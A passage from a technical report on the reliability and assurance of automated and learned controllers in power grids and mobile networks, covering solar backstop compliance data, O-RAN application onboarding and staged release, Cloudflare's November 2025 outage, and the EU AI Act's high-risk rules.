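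The formula assumes that the homes that ignore the limit export as much as they can. If they exported 2.5 kW on average, because their owners were using some of the power, the other sixteen could export 1.25 kW each. But a company that relied on this would be assuming that the owners who ignore the limit are also using enough power at home, for example by running an air conditioner.

### What devices did in emergencies and tests

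The best data on compliance come from emergency backstops. A backstop lets the market operator cut rooftop generation as a last resort to keep the grid secure. The operator instructs the transmission company, which instructs the distribution companies. In most schemes, the distribution companies then signal the inverters through a manufacturer's server. South Australia's newer systems receive the signal through flexible exports, as a limit of zero.

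AEMO reports results for four states, which use different methods:

| State and method | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, flexible exports (CSIP-AUS) | Emergency, February 2024, 889 sites | 74% cut exports, 12% went to the default limit, 14% showed no clear response |
| South Australia, flexible exports (CSIP-AUS) | Test, August 2024, 2,335 sites | 76% cut exports, 12% went to the default limit, 12% showed no clear response |
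| South Australia, older "relevant agent" scheme | Emergencies, November 2022 | About 30–40% responded |
| South Australia, older "relevant agent" scheme | Test, August 2024, 39,899 sites | 49% responded |
| Western Australia, Synergy's cloud platform | Regular tests | 70–75% responded |
| Queensland, signals through the power lines | Inspections, to May 2025 | 26% of installed devices passed at first |
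| Victoria, mostly CSIP-AUS | Installation records, June 2025 | 70–80% connected, not yet tested together |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the figures for flexible exports and Synergy count only correctly set up sites, while those for the older South Australian scheme include badly installed systems. The 2022 figure may be too high, because SA Power Networks was also raising the voltage at the time, which makes some inverters reduce their output.

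To estimate fairly how many systems will respond, the operator has to multiply two rates. In mature schemes, installers set up about 70 to 80 per cent of systems correctly, and 70 to 85 per cent of those respond. AEMO concludes that about 50 to 68 per cent of all the systems that should have a backstop may respond, which is below the 70 per cent that the twenty homes needed. However, these rates come from sudden activations across a whole network, and devices may follow a routine limit more reliably if they receive it hours ahead.

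The definition of a response is also loose. A South Australian site counted as having cut its exports if, within 50 minutes, they fell below 0.48 kW per phase, a threshold that includes 0.4 kW for measurement error. Twenty single-phase homes could pass while exporting up to 9.6 kW in total.

Batteries also make it harder to count how many sites comply. The August 2024 test of flexible exports left out 449 sites that were already exporting nothing. AEMO suggests that many of them had batteries that were charging from solar that morning. These sites cause no problem while their batteries charge, but the test could not show whether they would obey a limit in the afternoon, when a full battery leaves more power to export.

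### Bad installations and slow servers

In the February 2024 emergency, most of the uncontrolled exports came from systems that had never been set up properly. Sites in areas with flexible exports were generating about 11.1 MW, of which households used 2.2 MW. The signals and default limits cut exports by 4.9 MW, or about 55 per cent. Sites that had not passed the installation test exported 2.0 MW, sites that broke their fixed limits exported another 1.0 MW, and sites that had passed the test but did not respond exported 0.8 MW.

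Fixed limits need no internet connection or server, but only 40 per cent of the sites that had them complied in February 2024, because nobody checked them consistently. SA Power Networks then added these sites to its "traffic light" system, which requires solar retailers to meet a minimum compliance rate before they may connect more customers. By June 2025, 97 per cent of the sites complied.

Queensland's results also suggest that a reliable signal is of little use unless the receiver is properly connected. The state's distribution companies send a signal through the power lines to a small device that switches off the inverter. This method does not rely on the internet and has long been used for other purposes. But only about 71 per cent of the inspected sites had the device, and only 26 per cent of those passed at first. At these rates, fewer than one site in five would have responded. The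 usual faults were missing or badly installed devices and wrongly configured inverters. After the companies notified the installers, compliance at inspected sites rose to 59 per cent.

Some systems worked on the day of installation and failed later. AEMO lists likely reasons, including customers switching internet providers, changes to equipment in the home, overloaded servers, and updates to the inverter's software or the manufacturer's platform. The distribution company may learn of such a change only at the next test.

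Manufacturers' servers were a particular weakness in South Australia's older scheme. Each customer appoints a company, the relevant agent, to switch off the system on request. SA Power Networks telephones the agent, which sends a single signal to each home, so a home that is offline at that moment misses it. Response rates were 80 or 90 per cent at some agents and 10 to 30 per cent at others. Each agent's performance was fairly consistent across events, so a distribution company could use past results to decide how much to rely on each vendor.

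Many devices were also slow to respond. For four manufacturers, 40 to 55 per cent of devices took one to three hours, and another 10 to 15 per cent may have taken more than six. The market operator has 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after a fault, so it wants backstops to work within about 15 minutes, though it accepts 60 as a first target. A device that responds after three hours is too late to help, but a count of eventual responses would still include it.

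Some manufacturers connect each inverter directly to the distribution company instead of going through their own servers. This removes a possible bottleneck but costs more to develop. It also makes the inverter's software more important, since an update could change how the device responds to a limit. The section "Admitting and updating a vendor's controller" covers ways to check which software a device is running.

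Reconnection worked better than disconnection. After the August 2024 test, 95 per cent of the flexible export sites that had cut their exports were exporting fully again within an hour, and 99.9 per cent by the next day. In the older scheme, 26 homes took more than a month to recover, and six appeared not to have done so by May 2025.

### Limits that don't need the vendor

The manufacturers' part was unreliable, so SA Power Networks needed a way to reduce solar output without them. It can do this by raising the voltage on its lines. Inverters have built-in protection that reduces their output or disconnects them when the voltage is too high, so this works without an internet connection or a manufacturer's server. In an emergency in March 2021, higher voltage removed 40 MW of solar generation, direct control of large solar sites removed 17 MW, and the relevant agents removed 14 MW. In November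 2022, higher voltage provided at least two-thirds of the reduction.

Raising the voltage is a crude tool because it affects everyone on the line, and frequent use could harm customers' equipment. If it is not enough, the last resort is to disconnect whole neighbourhoods that are exporting more than they use, which leaves those homes without electricity. AEMO regards these measures as ways to gain time while vendors' devices become more reliable. Their record also supports keeping a fallback that no vendor's software can disable.

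### Nobody answers for the manufacturers' servers

Manufacturers now perform a task that grid security depends on, but no rule in the main grid sets how quickly or reliably their servers must respond. Most of them earn money by selling devices, not by running servers for years afterwards. Manufacturers told AEMO that better servers are expensive and that nobody has settled who should pay. They also complained that each distribution company interprets CSIP-AUS differently, which makes it harder to persuade overseas head offices to invest.

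One Victorian distribution company drafted an agreement that would have required a certain level of service from manufacturers, but it found no regulatory way to impose it. In Western Australia, by contrast, Synergy has contracts with some manufacturers that specify service levels, and it tests selected manufacturers every month. When a test reveals a serious fault, Synergy leaves that manufacturer's entire fleet out of its expected response until small tests confirm a repair. This keeps the grid operator from relying on devices that may not work, but it does not fix the devices.

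AEMO also reports that no organisation has a clear duty to check installations, correct faulty ones or restore a home that fails to reconnect. It adds that no framework ensures that manufacturers' systems meet suitable cybersecurity standards, and that no formal process assesses the risk of foreign companies controlling so many devices. If a manufacturer goes out of business or stops supporting its platform, its inverters may stay on roofs for years without anyone to pass on the limits. A default limit stored in the inverter would still restrict exports, but the home would lose the benefit of a variable limit.

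Regular tests of the whole system would reveal many of these faults, but by June 2025 only SA Power Networks and Synergy had activated their systems at full scale. Testing one state at a time may also miss overloads, because the same manufacturers serve several states and an emergency in two at once could overload a server that had handled each separately.

### New South Wales and the tests of 2026

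The published response rates cover events from 2022 to 2025. In August 2026, *Like a fire drill for the grid* (Parkinson, 2026) reported plans to switch off rooftop systems in another backstop test.

New South Wales is still preparing its scheme. The state postponed the requirement from earlier in 2026 to late in the year to give the industry more time, according to *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism & CER Installer Portal* (2026). Essential Energy, one of the state's three distribution companies, gives a starting date of 23 November 2026. The requirement will spread by postcode, reaching the whole state by early February 2027. Customers with a working backstop will be able to get flexible exports from the same November date, which gives them a reason to have it installed correctly.

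Two of the checks address faults that appeared elsewhere. Installers have to choose from a list of devices that comply with CSIP-AUS and that the distribution company has already connected to its system. They also have to complete a short test at the home to check that the system can communicate reliably over the internet, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026). But in South Australia, 12 to 14 per cent of the sites that had passed such a test showed no clear response to the signal. New South Wales should expect similar results until it has tried switching off the systems at many homes at once and counted how many responded.

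## Admitting and updating a vendor's controller

Some of South Australia's solar sites passed an installation test but later showed no clear response to a real signal. A vendor's learned controller can likewise pass an operator's checks and still behave badly in use. The operator can establish fairly reliably who made the software and whether anyone has altered it. But it has to run tests to find out what the software will do, and every update makes some of those tests out of date.

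Open RAN's third-party applications are a good example because researchers have written proposals for most stages of an application's life, from the vendor's package to removal.

### Signatures and onboarding

To sign a file digitally, the vendor computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The operator recomputes the hash and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature against it. If the check passes, the file is the one that the holder of the secret key signed.

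Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, describe an onboarding procedure for xApps that the O-RAN Alliance's security group has proposed:

1. The vendor sends the package to a trusted service provider, which verifies the signature, runs the xApp and checks the package's format.
2. If the package passes, the operator's management system signs it and adds it to a catalogue.
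3. The management system installs the xApp on the near-real-time RIC.
4. The xApp registers with the RIC, which verifies the signatures again and checks that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. Only then does the xApp get access to the platform.

Nearly all of this evidence shows where the controller came from. Only the trial run in step 1 provides evidence of how it behaves, and Katsis and colleagues object that the proposal does not define what the provider should test. The proposal is not yet a standard, and the specifications contain no comparable procedure for rApps.

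A valid signature also doesn't rule out tampering or faults introduced before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code before the company built and signed its software, so customers received a compromised product with a genuine signature. A controller with a fault from training would pass the signature check in the same way, even if no attacker were involved.

Katsis and colleagues suggest that vendors also supply benchmark data and a description of the training data. The operator could then run the benchmark in a controlled environment and compare the results with the vendor's. Since the vendor chose the benchmark, the operator should add its own cases, such as last year's busiest hour or a failed sensor. Another suggestion is watermarking, in which the vendor trains the model to give a known answer to a few secret inputs. A correct answer helps identify the model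 but does not show that its other answers are good.

### Identity and permissions

Registration gives the xApp an identity, and the operator attaches permissions to that identity. The permissions should specify which base stations the xApp can reach, what it can read and which settings it can change. O-RAN's control interfaces allow an xApp to move a particular phone to another cell, change the priority of that phone's data or alter a slice's share of capacity. An xApp that divides capacity between slices doesn't need permission to move phones.

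Permissions reduce the harm a bad xApp can do, but they don't show whether an xApp is bad. They also don't replace command limits, because an xApp with permission to change a slice's share can still set an unsafe value unless something else limits it.

Permissions do not restrict commands that bypass the component that checks them. *The xApp Store* (Rodgers and Harvey, 2025) reports that many existing xApps use the E2 interface directly, instead of going through the RIC platform, for speed. The paper's prototype store requires a manifest, a file that describes the xApp and the messages it sends and receives, and checks the xApp's behaviour against this file. Rodgers and Harvey tried to find undeclared communication by capturing network packets, but could not observe anything meaningful. An operator could instead configure base stations to reject commands from any source other than the RIC.

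### A rubric for the vendor's evidence

*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, May 2026) proposes a way to score the evidence that comes with an application. The rubric covers the vendor's development practices, a list of the software's components (a software bill of materials) and the record of how the vendor built and released the application.

| Level | Development practices | Components | Build and release |
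|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informal review only | No list required | Unsigned or unverifiable files |
| 1 | Documented process and basic review | List and basic vulnerability scan | Signed files, fixed version labels |
| 2 | Protected build and release systems | List, approved sources and monitoring | Controlled build with a verifiable record of its origin |
| 3 | Separation of duties, hardened build machines | List and documented handling of vulnerabilities or exceptions | Hardened build platform, protection against downgrades |

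The overall score is the lowest of the three. An application that scores 3, 3 and 1 is at level 1, whereas an average of 2.3 would hide the weak build record. The operator sets a minimum level for each environment, and a checking program accepts the application, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Chiu worked through three invented cases. In one, an attacker publishes a tampered update under a legitimate version label, and the checker blocks it because the signer or the build record does not match. In another, a malicious component with the same name as an internal one gets into the build, and the component list shows that it came from an unexpected source. In the third, an insider tries to give an xApp excessive permissions without the required approvals.

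Chiu did not run the checker on a real application or measure how long it takes, how often it is wrong, or whether human reviewers would agree with it. The rubric is a sensible basis for a purchasing contract, but nobody has shown how many bad applications it would stop.

The score also does not measure what a model does, although Chiu includes machine-learning models among the files that need a verifiable origin. CMARS, the slice allocator that overreacted to a tiny change in its inputs, could reach level 3 if its vendor built, documented and signed it properly.

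### Tests before the controller goes live

*MANATEE* (Montebugnoli, Bonati et al., 2026) describes a platform that moves an xApp through three test environments: a simulator with artificial traffic, an emulated network that runs real base station software, and a base station with radio hardware. A person approves each move. These tests give the operator its first direct evidence of how the xApp behaves, and each environment can reveal faults that the previous one could not reproduce.

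Open-source tools still limit what an operator can test this way. In Rodgers and Harvey's simulated network, xApps could read measurements but not control anything, partly because the software lacked the necessary functions. Their store could therefore test an xApp that monitors the network but not fully test one that steers traffic, whose faults would do more damage. Montebugnoli and colleagues likewise found few reference xApps with working control functions. *ONDT* (October 2026) proposes a digital twin, or virtual copy of the network, for experiments in which an application's commands affect its next measurements.

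### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new version receives live measurements and computes commands, but the equipment carries out only the old version's commands. The operator can log the new version's crashes, late decisions and forbidden commands without risk to users.

A shadow run cannot show the outcome of the new version's commands, because they are not carried out. If the new version tries to move phones out of a crowded cell, the phones stay where they are, so it repeats the request every second. The log then suggests that it issues far too many commands for that cell. In control, it might have solved the problem with one command, or overloaded the neighbouring cell.

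Staged release at first gives the new version control of only a small part of the network. The MANATEE platform installs it beside the old version with no traffic, then raises its share of traffic to 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. If the new version's performance or health checks deteriorate, the platform automatically returns to the old version. In tests with up to 600 messages a second, the releases caused no errors, and the extra software added less than a millisecond of delay.

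Those results show only that messages arrived. An xApp that promptly sends bad commands would still pass a check of delays and errors. The operator should also measure outcomes, such as dropped calls, data rates for protected users and takeovers by the fallback.

An operator should normally divide a release by cell, because two versions of a controller in the same cell can counteract each other. A website can divide a release by visitor, sending one in ten to the new version, because visits are mostly independent. To compare versions directly on one base station, MANATEE alternates between them, with a changeover of about six seconds.

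A release rule for a network of 1,000 cells might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and an operator would choose its own.

| Stage | Cells under the new version | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0 | 300 sampled periods without a forbidden command |
| Trial | 100 | 300 sampled periods without a breach of a guaranteed data rate |
| Expansion | 250, then 500, then 750 | One week at each step without a rollback |
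| Full release | 1,000 | Old version stays installed for another month |

From the trial stage on, the system would roll back automatically after any breach of a hard limit, or if dropped calls exceeded those in comparable cells on the old version by a fifth for two consecutive five-minute periods. Detecting such a rise could take almost 15 minutes, so the operator would still need command limits and a fallback in the meantime. At full release, no comparable cells would remain on the old version, which is a reason to keep a few on it for longer.

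### What 300 clean periods prove

The 3/n rule from the section on cooling plants is a shortcut for the following calculation. Let p be the probability of a violation in one period. If the periods are independent, the chance of 300 in a row without a violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

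This is weaker evidence than it may sound. A cell goes through 288 five-minute periods a day, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean nearly three violations per cell per day. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 periods without a violation.

The periods also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive periods in one cell last only 25 hours, and neighbouring periods have much the same crowd and weather. Sampling from many cells and days makes the periods closer to independent. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial, so a clean trial in an ordinary March gives no bound for a football final or a heatwave.

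Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A version with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a vendor submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The operator should therefore record failed versions as well as successful ones, and require a longer trial after a failure.

### Checking the software while it runs

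An intruder could alter an application after the operator has admitted it. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that the RIC check for this at regular intervals. The RIC sends the xApp a number, and a small program in the xApp combines it with the executable code in memory and returns a hash. The RIC does the same calculation on a trusted copy of the code and compares the results. Because the number changes each time, an intruder cannot replay an old hash.

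The team tested this with an xApp of about 10 megabytes. A complete check took less than 40 milliseconds with each of four hash functions. Checking 20 such xApps once a minute would therefore take at most 0.8 seconds per minute. However, 40 milliseconds is four cycles of the fastest xApp loop, so a check that coincides with a decision could delay it. The team did not test many xApps at once or a heavily loaded network.

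The check detected changes to existing code and newly injected code. It did not detect changes elsewhere in memory, because it skips the areas that a program may legitimately write to while it runs. A neural network's weights are usually stored in memory as data, so an intruder could replace them without the check detecting it. The operator can hash the weights file before loading it, but a controller that keeps learning has no fixed weights to compare.

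When a check fails, the RIC can cut the xApp off from control, reduce its permissions, quarantine it for inspection or shut it down. Each response can leave part of the network without its usual controller, so the operator needs a working fallback before switching on automatic checks. The scheme also assumes that the RIC is trustworthy, since a compromised RIC could report any result.

### Why an authentic controller can still be wrong

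Alimohammadi and colleagues use "known-good" to mean that the software matches an approved copy, not that its commands are right for the network.

Katsis and colleagues give the example of an xApp that forecasts traffic and moves phones away from cells where it expects congestion. If its forecasts are wrong, it can move phones into cells that are already full. They attribute this to a poisoned model, but a model that nobody has attacked can make the same error. Suppose a new housing estate opens after training, and the model keeps forecasting light evening traffic there. A command to move more phones into that area's cells would be wrong even though the vendor's signature is valid, the hash matches because nobody has changed the model, and moving phones is within the xApp's permissions.

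Misleading inputs can have the same effect. The O-RAN security group warns that, without touching the software, an attacker can mislead a model by slightly disturbing the radio signals behind its measurements. Only checking the command or its outcome can catch such errors.

### What to test again after a change

The remaining value of earlier tests depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the operator can normally keep | What it should check again |
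|---|---|---|
| New weights | Permissions, written limits and a separate monitor | Signature, reference hash, benchmarks, proofs, conflict profiles, shadow run and staged release |
| New input data, such as a different sensor or reporting interval | Evidence of the software's origin | Units, ranges, delays, benchmarks and the monitor's error margin |
| New limits | Evidence of the software's origin | Whether a permitted command always exists, whether the fallback can meet the limits, and where it must take over |
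| Another vendor's new or updated application | Tests of the controller on its own | Joint tests, priorities and shared capacity |

A proof no longer applies once the weights change. The other three changes can occur without any change to the vendor's product, so the operator can't rely on its version number to detect them. The operator has to record them itself and decide which tests to repeat. It also has to watch for model drift by comparing live data with the range the tests covered.

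A new limit can invalidate the fallback as well as the controller. If the operator of the equipment room lowered the maximum temperature from 26°C to 24°C, a fallback tested at a setpoint of 25°C would break the new limit.

Frequent updates make this harder to schedule. Ten applications with monthly updates produce 120 updates a year, or about one every three days. In the illustrative rule, the expansion stage alone takes three weeks, so several updates would overlap. If dropped calls increased, the operator might not know which update to reverse. The operator could combine updates into fewer releases or run them in separate parts of the network, but it would still need to test combined updates together. Some modifications also have legal consequences, which the section on the EU AI Act covers.

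### Rollback and removal

Rolling back to the vendor's previous version is less protective than using Simplex, which engineers designed partly for safe upgrades. This is because the previous version may have its own faults, and conditions may have changed since it last ran.

Reinstalling old software also doesn't undo the new version's commands. If the new version switched off a cell, the cell may stay off after the rollback. The operator has to restore the settings too, or at least check them. Montebugnoli and colleagues add that an xApp that stores trends or learned parameters may need to transfer them or warm up before it works properly.

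Rollback can conflict with security. Attackers sometimes reinstall an old version because it has a known weakness, which is why Chiu's highest level includes protection against downgrades. An automatic rollback also reinstalls an old version, so this protection can block it even though its purpose is legitimate. One solution is for the operator to keep a short list of earlier versions it still approves and to delete a version as soon as someone finds a serious weakness in it.

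MANATEE removes the old version once the new one has taken over all the traffic. To remove an application permanently, the operator also has to revoke its credentials and permissions and delete the A1 policies it created. The operator should then test the remaining applications together, because one of them may have relied on what the removed application did.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

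Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. One of its tools uses machine learning to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). The tool is a classifier and does not control physical equipment, but the outage is relevant because an automatic update to a learned component stopped a live service.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that the trouble began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a query return duplicate entries for a "feature file", which lists the request traits that the classifier uses. The system generated a new file every five minutes and distributed it across the whole network.

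The software that read the file reserved memory for features in advance, so it had a fixed limit of 200, well above the 60 or so it normally used. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the company's newer traffic software failed with an error that its code did not handle, and visitors received error pages. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots then blocked many real visitors.

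The failures began at 11:20 according to the post's text and at 11:28 according to its timeline. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. The network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated, which made the cause hard to find, and the team at first suspected an attack. The team stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had restored a good one by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

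Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the improvement plan that followed in December, explains why staged release had not helped. Cloudflare released new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback. It treated the feature file as configuration, so the file skipped those steps. The plan also identifies two places where a safe default could have kept traffic moving: the code that read the file, and the connection between the traffic software and the bot detector.

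In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed this work. Most internal configuration changes now reach the network in stages, with automatic rollback. If the software cannot read a new feature file, it keeps the old one. If there is no old one, it lets traffic through.

A learned controller's weights, limits and lists of permitted commands are similar files. They are data, but changing them can affect what the equipment does as much as new code can. They need the same staged release, and the operator needs a record of which version each site was using at any time.

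The response to a failure has to suit the equipment. A failed bot detector can reasonably let traffic through, since a few more bots do less harm than an outage. A failed monitor in front of a circuit breaker should not let unchecked commands through. It could hold the last approved command for a fixed time, if that is safe, and then hand control to the fallback. Before release, the operator can try an oversized file, an empty file and a missing file on a test system, and confirm that the fallback takes over each time.

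## The EU AI Act and government guidance on AI in industrial control

Most of the tests and limits described so far are optional for operators. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, will require some of them from December 2027, but only for controllers it classes as high-risk. Voluntary standards and government advice cover a much wider range of controllers.

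### When a controller is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes data centres and public mobile networks. Controlling chillers on a university campus, as BCOOLER did, would not be on the list.

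Whether the Act treats an AI controller for a base station, a grid battery or a data centre's cooling as high-risk depends on whether the controller is a "safety component". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines this as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the classification just by calling its product an optimiser.

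Recital 55, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one. A learned controller that runs the cooling all day fits less well, because the plant needs some controller. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the articles.

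The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, notes that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a further condition in the draft for high-risk status: the organisation using the system must be a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. The operator need not tell the vendor about its designation, but it can require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

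The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows where the boundary might run:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Direct safety function |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
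| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several, and does not act itself |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
| Optimises a communications network or predicts its load | No | No direct safety function |

Traffic lights need a controller, so the Commission does not seem to apply the recital's "not necessary" wording strictly. The grid examples are harder to reconcile. The same page's examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that detects anomalies in grid data for a person to check, and a vendor could describe the same product to fit either the high-risk or the not-high-risk example.

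Law firms also disagree about how broadly the draft interprets "safety component". Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) calls the interpretation expansive, while McCann FitzGerald calls the concept narrow. They differ partly because Jones Day is discussing components of regulated products, such as machinery, and McCann FitzGerald is discussing infrastructure.

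### An energy-saving xApp and an overload controller

The vendor of an xApp that switches off quiet cells to save electricity can point to the exclusion for performance optimisation and to the Commission's example of network optimisation. The opposing argument is that if the xApp fails and switches off the only cell covering a valley, somebody there may be unable to call an ambulance. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test based on consequences can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

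Under the draft, the xApp would probably not be high-risk, because the Commission looks for a direct link between the fault and the harm. For example, it excludes the imbalance forecast even though it accepts that a faulty forecast can affect grid stability. The operator could strengthen the case for exclusion by having the base station refuse to switch off any cell that provides an area's only coverage. The Commission excludes a similar system, which forecasts energy demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A separately enforced limit can therefore affect a controller's legal classification as well as its safety, so an operator that removes the limit may have to reconsider both.

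A learned controller that disconnects load when a transformer is about to overheat would be high-risk at a designated operator, because its purpose is to prevent damage to property. The vendor might argue that the controller is only one precaution among several, since a conventional relay would disconnect the transformer anyway. The Commission accepts that argument for the outage warning, which only informs people, but the controller disconnects load itself.

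Overload of a data link is different. It causes no direct physical damage, so a learned congestion controller looks more like network optimisation.

Some products serve both safety and non-safety purposes. For example, a battery controller might trade electricity for profit and also keep a transformer within its rating. The exclusion covers systems used solely for non-safety purposes, so this controller would probably be high-risk. The operator could instead use the learned controller only for trading and protect the transformer with a conventional relay, which is not an AI system. The operator would then have a better legal argument that the learned controller is not high-risk, and no vendor update could change the transformer's protection.

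A controller can also be high-risk as part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. That law covers base stations as radio equipment. But under the July amendment, an outside assessment required only because of radio spectrum or interference does not make a product high-risk.

### Duties on limits, oversight and fallback

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor is usually the provider and the operator is usually the deployer. Three of the provider's duties directly concern limits.

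- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. It must test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, so it cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limitations, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. For much infrastructure, that would be a reduced mode.
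- **Robustness (Article 15).** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, so a Simplex fallback would help a provider to show compliance, but the Act does not require that design.

Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not forbid fully automated operation, and that oversight can include built-in constraints the system cannot override. Such constraints are close to a command limit. The people responsible for oversight must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

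None of these duties includes a numerical limit, such as a maximum temperature or an acceptable failure rate. Providers of infrastructure systems also carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Sharma and Pursiainen object that laws and policies of this kind set only broad boundaries and rarely work out the details. The usual reply is that one law cannot set figures for fire alarms, water pressure and traffic lights, and that technical standards should supply them.

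The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Providers could not yet rely on that presumption for the three duties above, so an operator should ask a vendor which figures it chose and why.

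### What a supplier owes the provider

When a company builds an overload controller around another supplier's model, the amended Act requires the two to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the company, as provider, needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The text does not mention weights, so a provider that wants an independent laboratory to verify the neural network should write access to them into the agreement.

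An operator can also become a provider without intending to. If it buys an energy optimiser and uses it to prevent overloads, this change of purpose makes the system high-risk, and the operator takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then cooperate, which includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the operator targeted access for testing.

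The vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in a manual could therefore leave the operator with all of a provider's duties and no help from the vendor in meeting them. The European Union also made breaches of both supplier duties punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

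### Updates planned in advance

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

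Suppose the overload controller's vendor retrains it every month. The initial documentation could specify which data the vendor will use, how far the controller's responses may change, and which tests each version must pass. Versions within that plan need no new assessment, but a version that also starts operating circuit breakers on other lines may well need one, because its purpose has changed. If the plan only gave the vendor general permission to improve the model, it would be a weak basis for skipping the assessment.

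A high-risk controller that retrained every day, as BCOOLER did, would be practical only with such a plan. The operator would still need its own tests, described in "Admitting and updating a vendor's controller", because two versions that both fit the plan can behave differently in the operator's network.

### Dates and older systems

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament gave the same dates in its October timeline.

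Infrastructure systems that are on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Whether the Act covers an older learned controller therefore depends largely on whether new weights count as a significant change. A recital in the 2024 Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". On that reading, a privately owned operator could run an older controller for years, with routine updates, before the high-risk duties applied. An operator that wants the Act's protections sooner would have to ask for them in its contract.

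### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, by CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, is advice. It imposes no requirements and describes every action under it as voluntary. It recommends that operators negotiate contract terms on several points:

- details of the product's AI features, a list of its software components, and where its models run
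- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- whether the vendor may train on the operator's data
- whether the product can work on site without a continuous internet connection
- when the operator can switch AI features off

The notice would cover more than ordinary security flaws. The slice allocator CMARS, for example, had a dangerous fault even without an intruder.

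CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, it advises operators to add safety thresholds, alternative sensors or points where a person must intervene. It also advises them to log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

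Nobody can approve each command in a 10-millisecond loop, but people can oversee a controller in other ways. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements: full automation within preset limits, supervision with the power to override, approval before each action, and people setting only the goals and limits. One system can combine several of these. For example, a learned battery controller could act alone within its limits while an engineer approves every change to the limits and every reconnection after a fault.

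For fail-safe design, CISA recommends setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to control without AI. It also recommends that existing safety and emergency procedures cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

The guidance is less helpful for software that controls equipment than for software that advises operators. Both of its worked examples are about predicting when equipment needs maintenance. It also recommends designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access. That works for advisory software, but a cloud controller such as Google's must send setpoints back in. An operator following the guidance could run the controller on site or check every incoming setpoint at the network boundary.

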